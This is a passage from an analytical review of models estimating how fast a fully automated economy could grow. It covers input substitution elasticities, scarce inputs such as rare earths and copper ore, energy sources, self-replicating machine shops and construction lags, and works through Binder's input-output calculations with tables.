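In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019), Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar studied a shorter period, after the March 2011 earthquake in Japan interrupted supplies to Japanese-owned plants in the United States. In monthly data, they found that output at these plants fell about one for one with their imports, as it would if inputs had to be used in fixed proportions. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials. These plants were unusually dependent on their parent companies and had only months to respond.

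Long-run elasticities can be much higher. Peter and Ruane's *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* (2023) studied manufacturers in India after the tariff cuts of the 1990s. It found that plants readily replaced some materials with others when they had several years to respond to changed prices, with an elasticity well above 1. This is the best reason to doubt that Binder's fixed proportions hold for long. But the plants were choosing among materials that other firms already made in large quantities, and the tariff cuts made many of them easier to get. A worldwide shortage would leave fewer alternatives.

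Modellers sometimes borrow elasticities between capital and labour, although these measure a different kind of substitution. Binder took his plant-level values partly from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), which calculates the elasticity for US manufacturing as a whole from the behaviour of individual plants. The overall figure, 0.5–0.7, includes both changes within plants and shifts in production between plants that use more or less capital. Those shifts happen when customers move to a plant with a different method, which doesn't help when every plant in an industry needs the same component.

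The growth rate matters because short-run and long-run elasticities differ. If carmakers need five years to redesign their motors around a scarce material, an economy that grows at 3% a year expands by about 16% in that time, whereas one that doubles every year expands 32-fold. The long-run elasticity may apply after five years in both economies, but the second would go through five doublings with an elasticity closer to the short-run value. If AI could redesign the motor in six months, the second economy would double less than once in that time.

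### Weak links

*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, argues that a few poor inputs can hold back an entire economy, and uses this to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. Firms spend about half their revenue on intermediate inputs, so an inefficient power company makes steel more expensive, which makes machines more expensive, including those the power company buys. If inputs are also complements, high productivity in other industries does little to compensate.

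*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the argument to automation. In its model, as in GATE, tasks are complements, so unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines keep improving much faster than people do.

Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened had US firms automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Better machines would have had limited effect because people would still have done the remaining tasks at nearly the same pace. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms automated each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement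 "heroic" and their figures preliminary.

They also simulated future economic growth. When automation follows the historical pattern of the private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually becomes explosive, with income heading to infinity around 2060, but only once machines can do every task. Cunningham summarises a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh that makes a similar assumption about tasks but reaches full automation within 20 years, with growth rising to about 18% a year.

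The weak links in both models are tasks that need people, so the simulations are more relevant to GATE than to Binder's and Forethought's estimates, which start from full automation. The weak-links argument would apply after full automation only if some other input improved or expanded slowly, such as ore, a chemical process that takes a fixed time, or a component that few factories can make. Jones and Tonetti's model contains no such input, because a unit of capital can do any automated task.

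Jones and Tonetti's model suggests one way an economy can escape a weak link. It treats inventions as new procedures for tasks that have always existed. Farmers once tilled soil by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, and they use whichever procedure costs least. Because firms can switch procedures, they respond to changes in the cost of capital and labour more than the elasticity between tasks alone would imply. AI that invented new procedures quickly could also help firms switch away from scarce materials.

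The incentive to find substitutes would be strong. In the earlier example, where other inputs grow tenfold, the price of the fixed input relative to output rises 84-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than 300-fold at 0.2. Methods that nobody would consider today could become profitable at such prices. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* discussed two methods that already exist. One was winding motors with aluminium instead of copper, which makes them about 1.3 times larger for the same output but still acceptable for most industrial uses. The other was making oil from coal or natural gas, which companies have done commercially but which would need to expand a great deal.

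Britain's Industrial Revolution is a larger example. Before it, farmland supplied food, fuel and animal power, so large increases in population and capital should have raised land rents. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post about a study of the period, reports that population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed nearly flat. The likely explanation is that coal and steam power replaced much of what land had supplied. On this account, a good part of the acceleration in growth came from the economy depending less on land, its scarce input.

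The example supports the claim that substitutes for an essential input can exist, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they can replace it. Coal took many decades to replace wood, wind, water and muscle across the economy. AI would speed up the search for new materials and designs, but a new product also needs factories and suppliers, which usually start small. If a replacement industry begins at 1% of the scale its customers need and doubles every six months, it takes more than three years to meet today's demand. If demand also doubles every year, catching up takes more than six and a half years. Aluminium avoids most of this delay because producers already make far more of it than copper, but a substitute for rare earth magnets might not have that advantage.

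## Small and scarce inputs inside broad industry categories

Rare earth magnets have no separate row among the 398 industries in Binder's input-output table. In the model, each dollar that machine makers spend on metal products buys the industry's average mix. Real firms need specific products, so a motor maker that can't get magnets gains nothing from a surplus of bolts, even if statisticians count both as metal products.

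The capital data are less detailed, with only about 70 groups. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, chip plants are in the same group as makers of computers and measuring instruments, so the model assumes that a chip maker and a thermostat maker need the same capital per dollar of sales.

### Why a more detailed table gave a faster rate

Binder calculated the US growth rate at two levels of detail, both with free labour and present working hours. The rate is 0.54 a year with the 45-industry tables he used to compare countries and 0.61 with a 398-industry table, which shortens the doubling time by about eight weeks. He thinks the coarse tables give a lower rate because they average industries that need a lot of capital with those that need little.

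Suppose a category contains two products with equal sales. Makers of the first own $1 of capital per dollar of yearly sales, and makers of the second own $3, so the category average is $2. If a growing economy needs only the first product, using the average overstates the capital required by a factor of two, and splitting the category raises the estimated growth rate. If the economy needs only the second, the average leaves out a third of the capital, and splitting the category lowers the estimate.

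Going from 45 industries to 398 seems mostly to have separated out products that a growing economy doesn't buy. A still finer table might separate chip-making tools from other machinery, or magnets from other metal goods. The direction of the effect would depend on whether the goods that factories need to expand take more or less capital to make than the rest of their category. Splitting purchases further would also help little without equally detailed capital data.

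The 45-industry US figure also uses different capital accounts, a different year, and a cruder method of working out which goods make up each industry's capital than the more detailed US figure does. These differences may explain some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.61, although Binder attributes all of it to how industries are grouped. He expects more detailed tables to raise the other countries' rates by a similar factor, which would put the typical rich country near 0.6.

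### Goods that the country imports

Binder assumes a closed economy, with no foreign trade. American firms' purchases in the table include imported goods, so the calculation treats those goods as if they were made in the United States, using the average methods of the US industry they belong to. This approximation is fair for steel, which American mills produce in large quantities, but much less reliable for goods the country hardly makes, because the industry average then describes firms that produce other things.

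The country comparison has the same problem in a more extreme form. By this method New Zealand could grow at 0.64 a year, compared with 0.50 for Japan and 0.39 for Germany, even though New Zealand buys much of its industrial machinery abroad. The calculation replaces those imports with the output of New Zealand's own machinery industry, regardless of what that industry makes. A high rate therefore isn't evidence that a country could build everything it needs.

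Assuming that imports are made the same way as American goods could make growth look too slow for ordinary goods. Many of these imports come from factories that use more workers and less capital than American ones, which would suit an economy with cheap robots. For specialised goods with few makers, the assumption could make growth look too fast, because those makers' capital may not be in the US accounts at all. A table for the whole world would avoid the assumption, because the world has no imports, but it would still have to group products.

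### An essential part worth 1% of a machine

The two-good economy described earlier can show what a broad category might hide. In that economy, making $100 of machines a year takes $44.44 of materials and $166.67 of capital, which gives a growth rate of 0.6.

Suppose that every $100 of machines must also contain $1 of some part, such as a special bearing, that has no substitute. For simplicity, suppose too that the part's makers use almost no materials. If they need as much capital as materials makers do, $1.50 per dollar of sales, the economy's capital rises to $168.17 and its growth rate falls to 0.595.

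| Capital needed per $1 of the part | Capital needed for $100 of machines | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| No part required | $166.67 | 0.600 |
| $1.50 | $168.17 | 0.595 |
| $15 | $181.67 | 0.550 |
| $150 | $316.67 | 0.316 |
| Output of the part cannot grow | – | 0 |

Even if making the part takes ten times the usual capital, the doubling time lengthens by only about five weeks. Its plants would need about 110 times the usual capital to halve the growth rate. But if nobody can produce more of the part, machine makers cannot make more than $100 of machines a year, however much capital they accumulate.

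Suppose the part needs $15 of capital per dollar of sales, and statisticians count it as a material. Suppose also that materials makers sell nine times as much to producers of consumer goods, which don't contain the part, as they sell for use in machines. The combined category then has $445 of sales and $682 of capital, or $1.53 of capital per dollar of sales. A modeler using that average would calculate a growth rate of 0.589, when the true rate is 0.55. If the part's output could not grow at all, a table for the same year would have the same entries, so the modeler would still calculate 0.589, when the true rate is zero.

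Most tests of scarcity in this literature resemble the middle rows of the table. The modeller raises the capital required for each unit of an input and recalculates the growth rate. This method does not represent an input whose output can grow only slowly or not at all.

### Poorer ore

Fast growth would use up the best deposits first and push miners towards lower-grade ore, deeper wells and longer hauls. Binder tested this by multiplying the capital that mining industries need. He started from his rate of 0.79 a year, which assumes robots at central costs, plants staffed around the clock and no delays.

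| Industry | 2× capital | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Other minerals | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All together | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

Multiplying the capital that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need by 20 reduces growth less than doubling the capital that oil and gas producers need. The results in that first row imply that these mines make up only about a quarter of one per cent of the capital a fast-growing economy needs. As with the part in the two-good example, even very large increases in their cost barely affect the total.

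How much mining costs would rise depends on the metal. Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine and mill a ton of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, since ore of half the grade requires processing twice as much rock. The cost of smelting doesn't change, because smelters receive a concentrate of standard quality. Iron is hardly affected because its best and worst ores differ in grade by only a factor of about two. He estimates that mining capital per ton of iron would rise by 40% at most in an economy ten times the present size.

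Copper is the most important common metal with a depletion problem. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. Nearly all the 800 million tons ever mined are still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly another 800 million tons. Binder estimates that the marginal ore would then contain about 0.37% copper, and mining capital per ton would be 1.4 times today's level. At five times today's economy, the grade would fall to 0.25% and capital per ton would be twice today's level. At ten times, the grade would fall to about 0.15% and capital per ton would be 3.3 times today's level.

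He doubts the pattern holds much beyond that. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms mineral grains that a mill can separate from crushed rock. Its atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy growing at Binder's headline rate of 0.59 per year would reach ten times its present size in just under four years.

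Switching from copper to aluminium would reduce demand for mined copper but increase demand for electricity, because smelting a ton of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

Binder assumes that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital as today, and iron and the other ores about 1.5 times as much. He concludes that poorer ore would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. He thinks even this is too high, because it assumes that manufacturers keep using the same materials. He also argued in his interview with Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

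### Metals that come out of the ground together

Dysprosium, a rare earth, helps magnets keep their strength at high temperatures and makes up 2–4% of the weight of the magnets that need it. Miners get it mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where it occurs in fixed proportions with other rare earths. Total rare earth reserves would last more than 200 years at present production. But if demand for magnets grew five- or tenfold, miners would have to dig up and process 50 to 100 tons of rare earths for each ton of dysprosium, and buyers would not want most of the other rare earths.

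*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as a cost. The capital needed per ton of dysprosium rises 1.7-fold in an economy twice today's size, fourfold at five times and sevenfold at ten times. The growth calculation doesn't include these figures separately, because rare earth mines would fall into the same category as iron, gold and silver mines, for which Binder uses a multiplier of about 1.5. This omission hardly matters if cost is the only concern, since a fivefold increase for the whole category lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75.

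The more doubtful assumption is that spending more money would always produce more dysprosium soon enough. Few places produce it, and engineers would find it hard to avoid in the short run. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets. Motors without rare earths also perform worse.

Cobalt has a similar problem. Miners obtain almost all of it as a by-product of copper and nickel, so they can't expand its output without also mining more of those metals. Battery makers are already reducing their need for cobalt, and cobalt-free batteries have a sizeable share of the market.

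The world produces seven or eight tons of iridium a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms of it for each gigawatt of capacity, so a year's supply would be enough for about 19 gigawatts. Alkaline electrolysers, an alternative type, need no iridium. In all three cases, whether growth slows depends on how quickly buyers switch to the alternative. Binder's assumption of fixed proportions leaves out this switching.

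Binder's version of the model also represents by-products poorly, because it gives each industry only one product. Von Neumann's more general model allows a process to produce several goods at once, so it could in principle represent a mine that has to produce unwanted metals along with the wanted one. But this would require data on each process, which the government's tables don't contain.

### Oil and electric power

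Binder finds that oil has a physical limit as well as a rising cost. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. He estimates that about a third of the oil used so far, 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital. An economy four times as large would need three more copies of that capital, which would take 1,500 billion barrels, or roughly all the remaining recoverable oil, and leave none to burn for transport or heating. After including that fuel, he concludes that oil could supply about one more copy.

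The cost test does not account for how much oil and gas can be recovered. With five times the capital for oil and gas, the model still grows at 0.58 a year, so the economy reaches five times its present size in 2.8 years. Binder considers that size impossible to reach on oil with current technology. Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16% of the recoverable total, compared with 51% for oil. He expects gas to become a serious constraint when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

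He therefore also calculated growth rates for an economy without fossil fuels. He replaced every industry's purchases of coal, oil and gas with electricity, using one unit of electricity for every three of fuel because electric motors waste less energy than engines. This raised demand for electricity by 42%. He then modelled each type of power station as built from the goods in the table, with solar panels coming from the electronics industry and wind towers from metal producers. He took the costs from projections by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

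| Source of all electricity | Growth rate at 2023 costs | At 2030 costs | At 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The comparable figure with today's fuels is 0.79. Each row is for a grid with only one power source, which nobody would build, and Binder did not model the transmission lines and backup that a real mix of sources would need. Solar without storage is the fastest but supplies no power at night.

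His headline rate of 0.59 includes the doubling of mining capital, which gives 0.70 before delays, but none of these results. Every option in the table gives less than 0.70 at 2030 costs. With the same construction and delivery delays as in the headline calculation, an economy that ran on solar power and batteries would grow at a rate of about 0.40 and double in 1.7 years instead of 1.2.

### Payback times for single industries

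In the fourth part of his series, Binder looked for the industries that limit growth most. He calculated each industry's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. The economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any industry. For example, steel mills and the machines inside them contain steel, and making those machines uses up more steel. If a mill produces all of that steel in 18 days, steel alone would allow growth of up to about 20 per year.

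| Industry | Payback time with present methods | Payback time with electrified industry and solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

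These growth rates are not comparable with the 0.79 in the earlier tests, partly because Binder here leaves out the capital that firms need only for human workers. With present methods, no single industry is the main limit on growth. The longest payback time, 41 days, would allow a growth rate of about 9 a year, but the economy grows at only 1.15 because each industry also needs the others' products. Making energy free raised the rate only to about 1.5. If the energy comes from solar power, that industry takes 19 months to generate the electricity that went into its own equipment. This alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the rest of the economy lowers the rate to 0.48.

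A long payback time is therefore good evidence of a constraint, but a short one is poor evidence that no constraint exists. In the two-good economy, a part that needs $15 of capital per dollar of sales doesn't look like a constraint by this measure. Expanding its yearly output by $1 takes $15 of machines, which contain $0.15 of the part, so the payback time is 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. It would still be eight weeks if the world's only producer had no way to expand. The calculation measures how much of a product its own industry uses, which is very little for a tiny input.

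Binder reports no payback times for goods within an industry. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, but finds them harder to analyse from basic physics.

### Copying a machine shop

Another way to estimate a doubling time is to start from particular machines instead of industry totals. The engineer Carl Feynman did this in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), a post about a workshop that could build a copy of itself. Machinists have long observed that a good machine shop can make any of its own machines, given steel and enough time. Feynman took the weight and price of everything in a shop, subtracted the cost of the steel, and assumed that the rest of the price was labour. He estimated that one machinist would need about a year to copy the shop. A professional machinist he asked agreed, which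 Feynman counts as weak evidence.

He then imagined the same shop as a metal box one metre across, holding robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of their normal size. A cutting tool that moves at its usual speed has a fifth of the distance to cover, so each job takes a fifth of the time. The box works around the clock, which makes it four times as fast, but Feynman expects robot arms to be clumsier than a machinist and doubles the time to allow for that. The result is

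1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year

or about five weeks. Electric motors and ovens don't shrink so well, although he thinks this matters little. The products are also a fifth of the normal size, and weigh 1/125 as much. Since a small shop can build a slightly larger one, he suggests copying at the smallest scale for as long as possible and enlarging only at the end.

The calculation depends on a package of parts from outside. Feynman estimates that the box needs, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the electronics, copper wire, abrasives and tungsten welding tips. He calls the non-steel parts a "starter pack" and puts its weight at about a kilogram. One reader replied that weight was the wrong measure, because most manufacturing effort goes into such parts rather than shaping steel. Feynman agreed that they were far more valuable per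 kilogram. Another reader pointed out that Feynman had derived the proportions from the US economy, which gets much of its electronics from China and Taiwan.

The starter pack is an example of a small essential input. In Feynman's scenario, a single box on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic becomes a thousand in a year and a billion in three. The last doubling requires 500 million starter packs in five weeks, and the output of the factories that make them has to double as often as the number of boxes does. Feynman hopes that mass production will make the packs cheap, but a low price would help only if the output of electronics could also keep up.

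Electricity is a larger omission. Each box uses 3 kilowatts continuously, so a billion of them would need 3 terawatts, nearly as much as the world generates now. Feynman proposes that the boxes build windmills but has not worked out what tools or materials this would take. He also wants them to build steel mills, which can't be miniature because a small mass of molten steel loses heat too quickly. He guesses that the smallest practical mill would supply about 15,000 boxes. The five weeks don't include the time to build the mills or the windmills.

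In another forum estimate, a commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post that cites Feynman's five weeks, guessed that a machine shop would need much longer, about five years, to copy itself. The estimate leaves out the electronics, high-speed steel, diamond powder and perhaps bearings, which the commenter thought a shop could not realistically make. Much of the time would go on repetitive work such as making screws.

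Screws may explain much of the difference between one year and five. Feynman used market prices, and the price of a lathe includes screws that a factory makes by the million. A shop that makes its own, a few at a time, spends far more labour on each. He thought his method overstated the labour, because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit, but it leaves out the extra labour a shop needs without specialised suppliers. The commenter similarly concluded that machine shops rely on a world economy that can reproduce itself from raw materials much faster than any isolated shop could.

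| Estimate | Time to copy | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman, full-size shop with one machinist | About 1 year | Steel, electronics |
| Feynman, one-fifth scale, running continuously | About 5 weeks | Starter pack, steel, electricity |
| Forum commenter, full-size shop | About 5 years | Electronics, high-speed steel, diamond powder, perhaps bearings |
| Binder, whole US economy | 1.2 years | Nothing, but thousands of products share each industry |

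Older designs for self-copying machines have an even wider range of copying times. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 100-ton lunar factory, proposed by NASA in the early 1980s, that would copy itself in a year, and a 443-ton design that would take 53.7 years. It fits these and other designs to a trend in which copying time rises with the fourth root of mass. These two designs are weak support for that trend because they differ about fourfold in mass but fiftyfold in time, and both are plans, not working machines.

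Feynman wrote that the smallest system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy. A reader disagreed, because much of the variety in today's economy serves consumers or competition between firms. An economy without pianos, or with five models of car instead of a thousand, could still reproduce itself. If so, an automated economy might need far fewer products than the millions grouped into Binder's 398 industries, so fewer could become bottlenecks. But some of that variety makes production faster. Replacing carbide cutting tools with hardened steel ones would remove a supply chain, but steel tools cut more slowly, so every machine tool would take longer to make its own replacement.

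## Delays in building and delivery

In most of the calculations so far, every new machine starts work as soon as it is made. In practice, there is a lag between committing materials to a new plant or product and its first useful output. A power station, for example, ties up steel and concrete for a year or more before it generates anything. Lags matter little in an economy that grows at 3% a year, because output rises only about 6% during a two-year project. In an economy that doubles every year, output quadruples in that time. GATE has no such lags. Its adjustment cost makes fast expansion more expensive, but the new capital still arrives within the year.

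### A lag in a one-industry economy

Suppose a single industry owns capital K and produces a·K of new capital a year, which never wears out. With no lag, capital grows at the rate a. With a lag of τ years, the plants that open today consist of output from τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. If capital grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

g = a·e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more costly, which in turn slows growth. Repeated guessing solves the equation. For a = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, putting 0.8 into the right side gives 0.54, putting in 0.54 gives 0.61, and further rounds settle at 0.59. The half-year lag therefore cuts the growth rate by a quarter and lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14. (Binder's headline rate for the whole economy is also 0.59, but that is a coincidence.)

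| Lag (years) | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | If a = 1.6 | If a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.0 |

A lag that is short compared with the doubling time barely slows growth. At a = 0.8, a lag of five weeks lowers the growth rate by 7%. When the lag is as long as the doubling time, the growth rate is half what it would be without a lag, because the plants opening today were started when the economy was half its present size.

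Beyond that point, the lag largely determines the growth rate, and more productive capital helps much less. With a two-year lag, capital that is ten times as productive raises growth only 2.7-fold. Doubling the productivity of capital adds at most ln 2 / τ to the growth rate, or 0.35 a year for a two-year lag. The fastest growth estimates therefore depend most on short lags. A half-year lag has the same effect as making capital 35% more expensive at a growth rate of 0.6 a year, and about two and a half times as expensive at 1.8, which is close to the top of Binder's range for older production methods.

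### Lags in the input-output model

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to every capital good in the input-output table. Binder multiplies the amount of each good that industries need by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate and τ is the lag for that good, and then recalculates the maximum growth rate. Since the multiplier itself depends on the growth rate, he guesses a rate, solves for a new one and repeats until the two agree.

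Prices already include a small charge for waiting, because investors who tie up money in a half-built factory expect a return on it. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the same lag multiplies the cost by about five. Strictly, the calculation should use the growth rate minus the interest rate, but Binder leaves out the interest rate because it is so much smaller.

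He uses two lags, one for buildings and other structures and one for everything else, which he calls equipment. Structures make up about half of the capital by value. The results below use the central estimate of robot costs, assume plants are staffed around the clock and make no allowance for poorer ore.

| Equipment lag (years) | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
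| 0 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A one-year lag on structures lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.49. With two-year lags on structures and half-year lags on equipment, the economy still doubles in 18 months. The full model behaves much like a one-industry economy. With a half-year lag on every capital good, its growth rate is 0.58, compared with 0.59 from the one-industry formula with a = 0.79.

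These lags are averages over all the materials in a project, so they are shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes six months to build, the materials in its foundations are tied up for six months, but its last machines are tied up for almost no time. Binder therefore takes the lag as half the construction time. This works well for short projects, but at a growth rate of 0.6 it understates the cost of a three-year project by about an eighth, because the cost of tying up materials grows faster than the length of the delay.

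Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder treats Tesla's Shanghai car plant, built in 168 days, as current best practice for large industrial sites. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could build most structures in three to six months, for an average lag of two to three months. His headline growth rate assumes a six-month lag, equivalent to a one-year build, so it is cautious relative to that estimate. With equipment lags of 0.1 years, cutting the structure lag from six months to three would raise the growth rate from 0.66 to 0.70.

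Binder reads the table as showing that construction delays don't prevent rapid growth, and in August he wrote that the economy would still double in well under two years with delays included. That follows if the lags are even roughly the right size. But the calculation assumes the same lag for every structure, from warehouses to chip plants, and assumes that materials and parts move between factories instantly.

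### Lags for each industry

The third part of Binder's series replaces the two lags with separate ones for each industry. In principle, every purchase that one industry makes from another has its own lag, which would require well over a hundred thousand numbers. Binder simplifies this by treating each lag as the sum of two parts, one that depends on the product and one that depends on the buyer. The time to put up a factory building depends mostly on the type of building, while the time to get the plant running depends mostly on what it makes.

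He also applies delays to intermediate inputs and to replacements for worn-out capital. His figures come from construction records, chemical engineering references, chip makers and a US government survey of how firms ship goods. For each delay, he estimates its length today and a shorter length in an economy run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work people do.

| Delay | Examples of present values | Reduction in the AGI case |
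|---|---|---|
| Making large equipment | Power transformers 3 months, airframes 9–12 months, ship hulls 12 months | To the fastest times anyone has demonstrated |
| Starting up new plants | 19 industries, including metals, chemicals, chips and electric power | About threefold |
| Making materials and parts | Refined oil up to a day, steel 3 days, most manufactured goods 1–3 weeks, advanced chips 90 days | Threefold |
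| Farming and forestry | Crops 60 days, timber 90 days | 20% |
| Transport | Depends on the usual mode, from pipelines to aircraft | 1.3- to threefold |
| Curing and cell culture | Precast concrete 2 weeks, biological drugs 30–60 days | None |

The AGI case also removes all the time firms spend on regulation and administration. Some physical limits remain, since concrete has to set and furnace linings have to cure however many robots are on site.

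With these shorter lags, the growth rate is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.79 without lags. The two-lag model, with six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment, gives 0.63 to 0.66, so the extra detail makes little difference. Most of the slowdown comes from structures. Factories, offices and commercial buildings, and other non-residential structures together account for about 36% of the capital an economy needs.

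Delays in intermediate inputs are one way a long supply chain slows growth, even when every supplier can expand. Suppose a product passes through ten suppliers that each take two weeks and add the same amount of value. On average, the value in the finished product was added 11 weeks earlier. If the economy grows at 0.6 a year, suppliers must do about 14% more work than current finished output requires, because they are already working on the larger output to come. At a growth rate of 1.8 a year, the extra work is almost 50%. It increases gradually as the chain gets longer, and cutting each delay to a third would remove most of it.

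The 90-day lag for timber covers only cutting and milling trees that are already standing. When Binder raised this one lag to 365 days, to represent the time trees need to grow, his rates for an economy that can use older production methods changed by 0.15 to 0.45 a year. Trees take far longer than a year to grow, so existing forests would serve as a stockpile, and an economy that doubled every few months would soon need another source of wood or another material.

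Two other choices probably make the lags too short. Binder assumes that factories use inputs as soon as they arrive, so nobody holds stocks. But a manufacturer whose suppliers are all expanding at once might well want to keep a month's supply, which has the same effect as a month's delay. Binder also gives robots and data-centre services no lag of their own, although the materials and equipment used to make them have lags.

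### Build times and backlogs

A more consequential choice is to measure lags by how long a product takes to make, not how long a buyer waits for it. A large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity between a power station and the grid, takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years because manufacturers have long backlogs. Binder uses the three months, and treats the backlogs for transformers, turbines and aircraft as not affecting the maximum growth rate.

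Leaving queue time out of the production lag is right in steady growth. An order waiting in a queue uses no copper or steel, so a buyer who needs a transformer in two years can order it now at little cost to the economy. Queues also form because orders have grown faster than capacity, which can't happen on a steady growth path. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, treating a two-year queue as a two-year lag would multiply the capital cost of transformers by more than three, while the correct multiplier for a three-month build is about 1.16.

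When capacity is short, a queue for one product can delay everything that depends on it. Suppose a transformer accounts for 5% of a power station's cost and arrives a year after the rest is ready. The other 95% of the investment then produces nothing for a year. At a growth rate of 0.6, that delay raises the effective cost of this capital by about 80%. Buyers can avoid the loss by foreseeing the queue and ordering early, but not if the need arises suddenly or they misjudge the queue's length.

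Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that buyers wait longer for larger orders. A company that needs less than $30 million of computing for a new AI model can rent chips almost at once. Above that, it has to buy tens of thousands of chips and wait for delivery. Larger projects require new data centres and more chip-making capacity, which take several years. With the growth that Binder models, many industries would be in the same position as these largest buyers.

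Existing queues would shrink as suppliers expanded, though not immediately. If a transformer maker has a backlog equal to three years of its present output, a new customer waits three years. If output starts growing at once at a rate of 0.59 a year, the wait falls to 1.7 years. If that growth starts a year later, when the first new factory opens, the wait is 2.3 years. The manufacturer also has to want to expand, and it may not, because a long backlog lets it plan production with little risk, whereas a new factory pays off only if demand lasts.

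Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued about chips more than any other example. One suggested separating the most advanced chips from the rest, because extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, might be hard to expand quickly, while factories for older designs would be much easier to multiply. Binder's separate lags don't capture this difference, because an industry that makes both kinds of chip has a single lag.

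AI might shorten some of these waits. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by someone who works on chip yields, is sceptical overall, but predicts that AI will do the work of process and equipment engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster and help plan factories. This supports Binder's decision to leave out administrative time. The post also predicts better yields, which would raise output per plant because fewer chips would be spoiled, but a chip that takes 90 days to make would still take 90 days.

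### Plants that take three years

The earlier example, in which an essential part makes up 1% of a machine's value, shows how much ordering ahead matters. Without delays, making $100 of machines a year takes $166.67 of ordinary capital and $1.50 of capital for the part's makers, and the economy grows at a rate of 0.595 a year.

Now suppose that a plant for the part takes three years to come into service, and that builders must commit all its materials at the start. Everything else still has no lag. The growth rate satisfies

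g = 100 / (166.67 + 1.5·e^(3g))

and the solution is 0.571. Builders must commit the materials for each plant when the economy is about 5.5 times smaller, so the $1.50 of capital costs as much as $8.32 would without a lag. But even $8.32 is small beside the $166.67.

| Time to bring the part's plants into service (years) | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.571 |
| 6 | 0.506 |
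| 10 | 0.401 |

Even a ten-year lag lets the economy double in under two years. Binder used this reasoning to reply to the reader who worried about chips, arguing that more production can make up for longer lead times. The same applies to mines. On Binder's figures, the 2.6-year lag that a commenter on Forethought's note described would have about the same effect on copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines as needing seven times as much capital, and would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.775.

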